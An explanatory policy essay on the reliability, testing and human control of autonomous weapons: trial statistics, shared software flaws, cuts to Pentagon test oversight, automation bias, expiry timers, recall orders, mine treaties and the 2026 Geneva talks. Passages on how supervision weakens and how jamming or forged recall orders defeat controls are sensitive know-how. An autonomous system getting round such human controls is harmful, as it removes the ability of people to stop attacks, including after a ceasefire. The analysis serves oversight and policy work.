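Some organisations have made dangerous technology much safer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then began a programme called SUBSAFE, which checks each submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. In 2003 an admiral told Congress that the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could hold all their autonomous weapons to this standard. Submarine crews can also practise diving and navigating in peacetime, whereas a weapon that hunts targets does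 its real job only in war.

### What 300 successful trials prove

If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A weapon with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 trials without failing only about 5% of the time. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. (The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.)

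That bound covers only conditions like those in the trials. If 10% of missions take place in other conditions, the weapon might fail on every one of them, and the bound becomes

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

Another 300 successful trials in the old conditions would lower this only to about 10.5%, while 30 in the missing conditions would lower it to just under 2%, though with slightly less confidence because two separate bounds would have to hold. Testers should therefore run their next trial in the conditions they have tested least, but they can do so only if they know which conditions are missing and can reproduce them.

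The trials also have to be independent. If a fault appears only during a type of radio interference that occurs on 1 day in 100, a team that runs all 300 trials over three days has a 97% chance of never encountering the interference. For detecting this fault, the 300 trials are equivalent to only three independent ones.

Even a very low failure rate can mean many failures in a large war. Scharre considers a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces, a rate most officials would probably call safe. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to establish that rate. Patriot batteries potentially had millions of encounters with friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, and at that rate, three million encounters would lead to 300 mistaken attacks.

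### A flaw that every copy shares

A commander who sends out 100 weapons, each with a 1% chance of failing, should expect one failure on average. That average is the same whether the weapons have independent faults or share one flaw, but the possible outcomes are very different.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fail | 37% | 99% |
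| Chance that 10 or more fail | Less than 1 in a million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

The weapons with the shared flaw look better on almost every mission, so a run of good results is weaker evidence that they are safe. They are also more dangerous if harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, a government might be able to apologize for one attack during a truce, but a hundred could restart the war.

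People tend to make more varied mistakes, as Scharre points out, though soldiers who had the same poor training may well repeat each other's errors. Real weapons also fall between the two columns, because copies with identical software may be flying in different weather. Shared software also makes flaws easier to fix, because programmers can correct every copy with one update if the weapons can still receive it.

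### How much harm a failing weapon can do

Semi-autonomous weapons also share software flaws, but their operators can stop using them after the first mistake. A weapon's damage potential is the harm it could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the weapon's warhead and type of target, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person needs to intervene.

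He compares four weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars. If that seeker began to mistake civilian radars for enemy ones, the results would differ as follows:

| Weapon | How long it can search | Wrong targets before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| HARM anti-radiation missile | About 4.5 minutes of flight | One, close to the radar that the crew chose |
| Harpy loitering munition | Over 2.5 hours | One, anywhere in a wide area |
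| Drone that asks before each attack (hypothetical) | Many hours | Usually one, if the operator approves it |
| Drone that attacks without asking (hypothetical) | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow |

Scharre also asks planners to add up the damage that all weapons of the same type in use at once could do. Fifty autonomous drones with six missiles each could make 300 wrong attacks. If each drone attacked once every 20 minutes, and operators could ground them all within 20 minutes of the first mistake, the total would be about 50.

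These comparisons support the claim that autonomous weapons carry a different kind of risk, as long as the weapons are otherwise alike. They don't show that every autonomous weapon is more dangerous than every crewed one. As Scharre notes, a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs could do far more damage than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

### What each kind of test adds

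Simulation lets developers run a weapon through millions of missions, including some too dangerous to stage. DOT&E says live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", so testers need simulation for the rest. But someone has to compare the simulation's predictions with physical trials. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one longer-term test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

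Red teams play the enemy and look for the conditions in which a weapon performs worst. They can prove that a weakness exists but not that a weapon has none, because their search may miss some. In 2025, DOT&E judged 4 of 12 American systems unable to survive expected threats and 2 only partly able to, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. It also reports that cyber testers were barred from some networks and subsystems, a limit that a real enemy would not observe.

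Field trials use real hardware, real weather and the soldiers who will operate the weapon, so they can expose problems that simulations leave out. They are expensive, and few ranges are large enough for the newest weapons. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* describes a new long-range anti-radiation missile whose reach and advanced functions exceed what most test facilities can handle. Only one of its three tests in fiscal 2025 succeeded, and range safety staff ended the flight in one of the other two. With one success in three tests, the true success rate could plausibly be from 1% to 91%.

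Staged release means giving troops a few weapons, watching how they perform, and sending more if the results are good. Troops use the weapons in real conditions, and a shared flaw affects five weapons instead of 100. A fault that appears in 1% of missions has about a 40% chance of showing up in the first 50 missions and a 95% chance of showing up in the first 300. DOT&E plans to use data from early releases, but it also lists early fielding without operational testing among the reasons some test programmes were inadequate. Early release adds useful evidence to earlier tests, but if it replaces them, the first troops to use the weapon, and any civilians nearby, are exposed to faults that could have been found on a test range.

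All four methods are much better at finding mistakes in perception than at finding outdated orders, because a weapon carries out an outdated order just as it did in its trials. Testers can announce a mock ceasefire during a flight and check whether the weapon responds, including when they jam its radio. This test is worth doing, but it covers only the political changes that someone thought to write into the exercise.

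### American testing in 2025 and 2026

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defence secretary an independent account of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In 2000 the office wrote that weapon technologies were "outdistancing our ability to adequately test systems". It repeated the sentence as still accurate in its 2021 report, reproduced in USNI News' *Pentagon’s Director, Operational Test & Evaluation 2021 Annual Report* (2022).

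In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4, which it describes as similar to the previous nine years. The test plans it approved with conditions often included too little testing in arctic and tropical environments. Of the 11 systems it could assess, it found 4 (36%) effective in combat, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to establish a decline, and most of them were not autonomous weapons. DOT&E also reports that American ranges cannot fully test long-range attacks by networked weapons, which is how many autonomous weapons would fight.

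In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions the law didn't require and cut its civilian staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 posts, perhaps because GAO's table leaves some out. According to GAO, the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

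The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but this overstates the change because the office merged some entries and kept some oversight of others. The gap in oversight may be bigger for weapons that the Pentagon buys through a fast-track process. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but had only 15 on its list in February 2026.

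Hegseth presented the cuts as a way to save money. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were made at least partly because the office planned to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile-defence system.

In 2026 the office also removed its annual reports from public view. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The worry is reasonable, but the reports also let outsiders check whether anyone has corrected the faults. In an August letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two members of Congress pointed out that when a report is restricted, the law requires the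 office to give Congress an unclassified version at the same time.

The cuts leave fewer people looking for defects while the Pentagon is trying to field weapons faster. This does not prove that a defective weapon has reached troops as a result.

### Comparing machines with people

People also misread situations they haven't faced before. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The US Navy's investigation found that crew members had reported the aircraft descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it climbing.

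The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that autonomous weapons should be judged against the soldiers they replace. An imperfect weapon can still reduce civilian deaths if it does better than those soldiers. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can wait for better information when a soldier would shoot to protect himself. If such weapons would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use them because they sometimes fail would mean more civilian deaths.

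This is a serious objection to anyone who counts only machine failures. Whether it succeeds depends on how often conditions are unfamiliar. Say a weapon attacks the wrong target in 0.5% of familiar engagements and 30% of unfamiliar ones, while human crews do so in 2% and 5%. If u is the share of engagements that are unfamiliar, the weapon makes fewer mistakes when

0.5(1 − u) + 30u < 2(1 − u) + 5u

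which means when u is below about 6%. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for people and machines on the same targets in the same conditions. An army could therefore be right to use the weapon in a long war over familiar ground and wrong to use it in the first week of a new one.

The average also doesn't account for flaws that systems share. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same airliner and judged that it was no threat, the opposite of what the other crew concluded. Two ships running identical automatic software on the same data would probably have done the same thing.

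Scharre prefers to combine people and machines rather than choose between them, as in C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire near them, and a person confirms each target. On the Vincennes, a software warning that the aircraft was climbing might have prevented the attack while leaving the decision to the crew. This approach works only if the person has time to think and a link to the weapon.

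### The cost of waiting

People may die while a better weapon is still being tested. Suppose a city faces 100 attack drones a month, existing defences stop 70 of them, and every two that get through kill one person on average. A new autonomous interceptor that stopped 90 would save 10 lives a month. Delaying it for six more months of testing would mean 60 more deaths, so the tests would be worthwhile only if they could be expected to prevent more deaths than that.

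Scharre accepts that armed forces should weigh the risk of not using a weapon. By his count, at least 30 countries already have air and missile defences that can fire without waiting for approval. The case for fielding a weapon quickly is strongest for these defences, which shoot at objects over a known area while a crew stands by to switch them off. It is much weaker for a submersible that hunts ships for two months out of contact, because fielding it a few months sooner would save fewer lives and a mistake could start a war.

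### Whether broader models would cope better

Some machines can now adapt to new situations, a flexibility that Scharre wrote in 2016 autonomous systems lack. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, no leading model scored above 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard setup. Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that used features designed by OpenAI.

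A weapon with this ability might recognize that a street full of ambulances calls for a different response from an empty road. But models like Astra run in data centres, and a drone that has to fight without a radio link must carry its model on board. Ukrainian drones do this with small, specialised models. This limit may not last, because small models will probably improve and a large vessel could carry more computers than a quadcopter.

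Reliability is a harder problem. A game player can try a move, see the result and try another, but a weapon can't undo an attack. Astra's score also varied by 37 points depending on the software around it, so testers would have to evaluate the complete weapon and not just its model. Even a weapon that got 99.9% of its targeting decisions right would have a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 decisions.

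Adaptability also makes testing harder. Scharre argues that a more sophisticated system can handle more situations but is harder for its operators to predict. A munition that reacts only to listed radar signals can do little that would surprise its crew, while a model that generates its own solutions could do things that no tester thought to look for.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Doubts about reliability also led to a public dispute between the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. In a statement on 26 February 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that leading AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run them. He refused to remove Anthropic's restriction on using Claude for such weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

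The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But it still insisted on being allowed to use Claude for all lawful purposes and said no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The two sides disagreed less about what Claude could safely do in early 2026 than about who should decide when that changes. Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, so permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes could later cover them, whatever officials intended at the time. The Pentagon has a fair point that a supplier that refuses all such uses can't account for how a particular weapon performs in trials, and that elected governments answer for military decisions in a way that companies don't. But its case depends on trials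 good enough to show whether a weapon is safe to use, and nine months earlier it had cut the staff of the office that checks those trials.

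## Limits on use, human supervision and recall

Armed forces can't test a weapon in every condition, but they can restrict where it operates, what it may attack and how long it runs. They can also require a person to approve its attacks, or keep the ability to recall it. Few of these measures work equally well against failures caused by changes in combat conditions and those caused by changes in politics. For example, keeping a drone out of a town may prevent it from encountering scenes that were missing from its training images, but it could still attack elsewhere after a truce.

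### Limits on place, target type and number of attacks

Limits on where a system may be used work well when the mix of objects differs from one area to another. In the earlier example, 98% of a detector's selections were right where half the vehicles were military, but 49% were right in a town where only 1 in 50 vehicles was military. A commander can avoid the higher error rate by keeping the detector out of the town, without changing the software.

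Such limits can also keep a learned system in conditions similar to those it was trained on. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Project Maven's image recognition at first had representative training data only from the American war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the software was of little use for monitoring refugees there until its training data included satellite pictures of Ukraine. A rule limiting Maven to the regions in its training data would have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the results.

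Conditions can still change inside the area where a system is allowed to operate, for example when snow falls or refugees arrive. Limits on target type depend less on the surroundings. Few harmless objects transmit like a military radar, whereas many look like a lorry from above. If a system is barred from attacking people, its software also doesn't have to distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one who is still fighting.

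After a political change, limits on place and target type help only if they happen to match the new policy. If a government promises to spare refineries, a weapon already barred from attacking them still complies with policy. But a truce along the whole front rules out every target, including those inside the permitted area.

A cap on the number of attacks reduces the damage a weapon could do, whatever caused the failure. The 50 drones in the earlier example carry six missiles each, so they could make 300 wrong attacks. If each drone had to stop after one attack and wait for a person's permission to continue, they could make only 50. However, a drone without a working link could then use only one of its six missiles.

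### Automatic expiry

A time limit helps most with political change. After a ceasefire begins, a weapon keeps operating until its operators recall it, its timer expires or its fuel runs out, whichever comes first:

unwanted hours = min(recall, timer expiry, end of endurance) − start of ceasefire

Suppose a munition that hunts radars can fly for 12 hours. It loses contact with its operators at hour 1, and a ceasefire begins at hour 4. Because nobody can recall it, it stays dangerous for the first 8 hours of the ceasefire. A timer that stops it at hour 6 would cut that to 2 hours, and one that stops it before the ceasefire would cut it to zero. If the operators regained contact at hour 5 and recalled it immediately, it would be dangerous for 1 hour of the ceasefire, with or without the 6-hour timer.

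The timer also reduces the time available for searching. Suppose the munition needs an hour to reach its search area and then has a 10% chance of finding an enemy radar each hour.

| Timer | Unwanted hours if a ceasefire begins at hour 4 | Hours of searching if the war continues | Chance of finding a radar if the war continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0 | 2 | 19% |
| 6 hours | 2 | 5 | 41% |
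| 9 hours | 5 | 8 | 57% |
| None | 8 | 11 | 69% |

A munition with a 6-hour self-destruct timer can search for 5 hours instead of 11, so each hour of searching costs about 2.2 times as much. An enemy that learned the setting could also switch its radars off for 6 hours and then back on.

Planners have to choose the timer without knowing when a ceasefire will come. If one is equally likely at any moment in the 12 hours after launch, a munition without a timer stays active for an average of 6 hours after the ceasefire, and one with a 6-hour timer for 1.5 hours. If the commander launches a second munition to cover the other 6 hours, the average rises to 3 hours, which is half the risk of using no timer but takes twice as many munitions.

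Timers are less useful in unfamiliar conditions. A weapon that runs for two hours is more likely to stay in the weather its crew saw at launch than one that runs for two months, but it can still make a mistake over the first street it reaches. Expiry can also be dangerous, because people may die if the air-defence battery protecting them switches off during a missile attack.

Designers can instead measure the time limit from the last contact, so that each signal from the operators allows the weapon to continue for, say, two more hours. The munition in the example would stop at hour 3, an hour before the ceasefire, while one that stayed in contact could use its full endurance. However, an enemy could stop the munition by jamming it for two hours, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons. With a longer limit, the enemy would have to jam the weapon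 for longer, but the weapon could also operate for longer after a truce.

### Recall

Recall works better after a political change than in unfamiliar conditions, because a government that agrees to a truce knows it has done so. But when a classifier starts to mistake farm machines for tanks, perhaps nobody will know that the weapon needs recalling.

A recall order can also get through jamming that would block a supervisor's video feed, because it needs a much lower data rate. The video might need 2 million bits a second, while a 100-bit order sent over 10 seconds needs only 10. In principle, if both were sent with the same transmitter power and bandwidth, a jammer would need about 200,000 times as much power to block the order as to block the video. Navies already use very low frequency radio to send short messages to submerged submarines.

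A recall order works only if the weapon carries a receiver, and the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The weapon also has to check that the order is genuine, because an enemy who forged one could recall a whole force.

Recall and expiry work well together. If 60 munitions are in the air when a truce begins and a recall order reaches 90% of them, 6 keep searching for targets. An expiry timer limits how long those 6 remain dangerous.

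### Approving an attack and stopping one

Requiring a person to approve each attack can help when combat conditions or politics change. The operator may recognize a snow-covered tractor that the software has labelled a tank, and can refuse every attack after hearing about a ceasefire.

The benefit of human supervision in unfamiliar conditions depends on how carefully the operator checks. In the town in clear weather, the detector selected 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. An operator who rejected 90% of the civilian vehicles would let 2 through, while one who rejected only 30% would let through 14. The operator's task is much easier in a ceasefire, because they don't need a better view of the vehicle and only have to know that the order to attack no longer stands.

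Approval and supervision differ most when the link to the operator fails. A weapon that needs approval then doesn't fire, while a supervised weapon may continue unless its designers have programmed it to stop. NDTV reports that the revised American targeting doctrine predicts a shift towards supervision and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions, but doesn't provide them.

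### Why supervision weakens

A supervisor may have too little time to stop an attack. Suppose a drone attacks 4 seconds after selecting a target. The video takes 1 second to reach the supervisor, who needs 5 seconds to understand the scene and 1 to press the stop button, and the command takes another second to reach the drone. The drone receives the command 8 seconds after selecting the target and 4 seconds after it attacks, though the command can still prevent the next attack.

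Each additional drone takes up more of a supervisor's time. If each drone selects a target every five minutes and each selection takes 10 seconds to check, 30 drones occupy one supervisor completely. With 60, half of the selections go unchecked.

Even a supervisor with enough time may trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it against other information. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a similar tendency in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, participants in a simulated drone task identified targets as enemies or civilians, and a robot then gave its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their answers in most of those cases, which made their identifications much less accurate.

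Changing one's mind is reasonable if an adviser usually knows better, and the participants weren't trained crews who had worked with the robot for months. But the experiments show that having a person make the final decision may add little protection, because someone who gives way whenever the machine's answer differs from theirs won't correct its mistakes.

Training may help, but a short introductory course might leave a crew more trusting than before. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more. The participants came from the general public, so trained officers might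 behave differently.

Time pressure strengthens the bias, according to research cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group also cites the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who argue that decades of automated air defence have gradually made a reduced human role seem normal. They say supervision is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around it, and can question its answers.

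### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The proposal excludes defensive systems that must fire without delay, such as those that shoot down missiles. In 5 seconds, a missile travelling at 1 km a second covers 5 km, while a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres.

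The group says that people need at least 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that more time clearly helps, up to about 7 seconds. One of the studies it cites for this is a laboratory test of how quickly drivers understand traffic. Drivers know what a road should look like, but an operator may be looking at an unfamiliar village through a poor camera, so 5 seconds could easily be too short.

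The group's own evidence raises the same doubt. The group says that automatic and manual operation are practically indistinguishable when a crew has 10 seconds or less, and it believes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no more than that. A 5-second minimum would allow an operator only half that time. The exclusion for urgent defence might also have exempted the Patriot.

The group says the delay is necessary for judgement but does not guarantee it. A five-second delay is more useful after a ceasefire, because an operator who already knows about the truce can refuse at once. The rule would also treat attacks without a link as exceptions that somebody has to justify, which may matter more than the exact length of the delay.

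It also proposes that developers document a system's training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses before they can win a contract. A commander could then compare the training data with the place where the weapon will operate. This would help with distribution shift, but the document could hardly account for a ceasefire negotiated after it was written.

### What the law on mines requires

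Mines also attack without a person choosing each victim and can remain dangerous after a war ends. States have agreed on time limits for them since 1907, when the eighth Hague Convention set rules for naval mines that explode on contact. A mine without an anchor must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so once it misses.

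The one-hour rule works like the lease described above. If it applied to the munition that lost contact at hour 1, the munition would be harmless by hour 2, well before the ceasefire. The rule for anchored mines limits where a mine may stay armed, allowing it only while the mine remains where its crew put it.

Amended Protocol II (1996) to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may remain active. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, usually when a battery runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines still works after 120 days.

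If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails 10% of the time, the back-up can fail 1% of the time and the weapon will still meet this standard, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A drone could use the same design, with a software timer and a separate fuse battery that runs down whatever the software does. Testers could check such a standard, but they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 weapons stay dangerous.

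The protocol exempts hand-laid anti-personnel mines from these mechanisms if they lie inside a marked, fenced area that military personnel monitor. By analogy, a supervised gun that defends a known base might not need a timer, while a munition out of contact would. But 30 days would be far too long for a weapon that moves. Unlike a mine, which endangers whoever comes to it, a submersible could cross an ocean in a month and search for ships on the way.

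The naval rules have not kept the sea free of drifting mines. Some reached the waters near the Bosphorus in March 2022. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other, and in such cases it is hard to establish who broke a treaty's time limit.

### American rules

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its list of causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already included "communications degradation". Under the 2023 version, autonomous weapons should complete their attacks within a period and an area consistent with their commanders' and operators' intentions, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. This covers both failures in principle, but the directive doesn't specify a number of hours or what a weapon should do when it can't reach an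 operator.

Under the directive, senior officials review a weapon before it is developed and deployed, according to the Department of Defense. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through these reviews (DefenseScoop, 2026), so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. A measure described by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls for the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver of the directive within 30 days, giving the reasons and expected duration.

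The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the rewrite of the directive and requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. There was no public sign of the rewrite by early December, three months after it was due. Yearly reviews could let officials add lessons from the field to the rules sooner, but also loosen the rules more quickly.

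An audit suggests that written guidelines don't always change what developers do. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without such monitoring, a commander might not learn that conditions had moved outside the approved limits.

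Ten projects are too few to estimate precisely what share of officials didn't know about monitoring. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

Congress may turn some of this policy into law. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill of June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, have a means of intervention or termination, and record how they select targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could provide some of the missing evidence on how often such weapons fail. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

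The Senate text is largely based on a bill that Senator Jack Reed co-sponsored. After the Democrats' victory in the November elections, he is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the provisions fail this year, he will be well placed to reintroduce them.

American allies describe human control in different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An engineer cannot determine from either phrase how long a weapon may operate after it loses contact with its operator.

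### The November 2026 review conference

States party to the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide how to follow more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

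About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report, says that American and Russian diplomats had already removed from the draft, in September, a requirement for autonomous weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. They also deleted a provision for a person to check certain targets identified by AI before an attack. Dropping the reliability requirement weakens protection against failures in unfamiliar conditions. Dropping the human check affects failures caused by political changes as well, because the person who checks the target could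 also know about a truce.

### Confidence-building measures

Rival governments can reduce some risks without agreeing on which weapons to ban. In their 2021 study for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre discuss marking autonomous systems, keeping them out of certain areas, and reaching an agreement on incidents.

A drone boat could carry a distinctive light or transmit a signal showing that it has no crew and selects its own responses. A foreign captain would then know that slowing down or turning away might not calm the encounter. Marking the boat would also help an enemy find it, so navies would be more likely to accept marking in peacetime than in war. The light alone would not confirm what software the boat was running.

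Off-limits areas are easier to check than limits on software, because outsiders can see where a boat is but can't see its code. For instance, two governments might agree to keep armed autonomous vessels 20 km away from a disputed reef. A boat that misread a fishing fleet or missed a change of orders would then be farther from where a clash is most likely. The rule would fail if a boat lost track of its position, and either government could abandon the rule at the start of a war.

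The model for an incidents agreement is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, provided signals for ships operating close together, and led to yearly meetings where officers discussed incidents. A version for autonomous systems could require a government that lost contact with a weapon to report the loss and say when the weapon would expire.

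In Leys's scenario, if Washington had said before the talks that several submersibles were out of contact, Beijing would have had less reason to think the attack on the Chinese cruiser was deliberate. Chinese ships could also have avoided the area until the submersibles expired. Such a warning would reveal where some of the submersibles might be, but a navy would accept this more readily once it wanted the fighting to stop.

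### A ban, regulation or national rules

Supporters of a ban can argue that if no test can cover every condition and operators often defer to the machine, rules about proper use may provide less control than they appear to. A ban would also be simpler than a standard such as "appropriate" judgement, which each government can interpret for itself. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Geneva outcome a weakened result, and campaigners warned that the technology could advance faster than regulation.

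A ban on every autonomous weapon would cover air defences that many countries have used for decades. The ICRC therefore proposes prohibiting only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest. "Unpredictable" would need a definition, since even a well-tested weapon has some chance of surprising its crew.

In 1997, governments that wanted stricter rules than the timers in Amended Protocol II negotiated the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether, outside the CCW. They didn't need the consent of the United States or Russia, and neither joined. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, so a similar treaty is possible. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty because they feared Russia. A ban without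 the main military powers may lose members that feel threatened.

Regulation would let armed forces keep weapons they consider useful while limiting where, for how long and against which targets they use them. Amended Protocol II shows that states can agree on specific failure rates. But software makes compliance harder to verify. An inspector can test a sample of mines, but a government could remove a drone's timer with an update the day after the inspection. A ban would also be hard to verify, since a government may be able to make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous just by switching off the approval step.

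National rules can be detailed, can change as the technology does and don't need Moscow's consent. A government also benefits from putting timers on its own weapons even if nobody else does, because they help its leaders keep a promise to stop fighting. But a new administration can rewrite the rules, and the GAO survey suggests that developers don't always follow existing guidelines. National rules also don't protect a country's ships from a foreign weapon that hasn't received the signal to stop after a truce, which would require the other side to use timers too.
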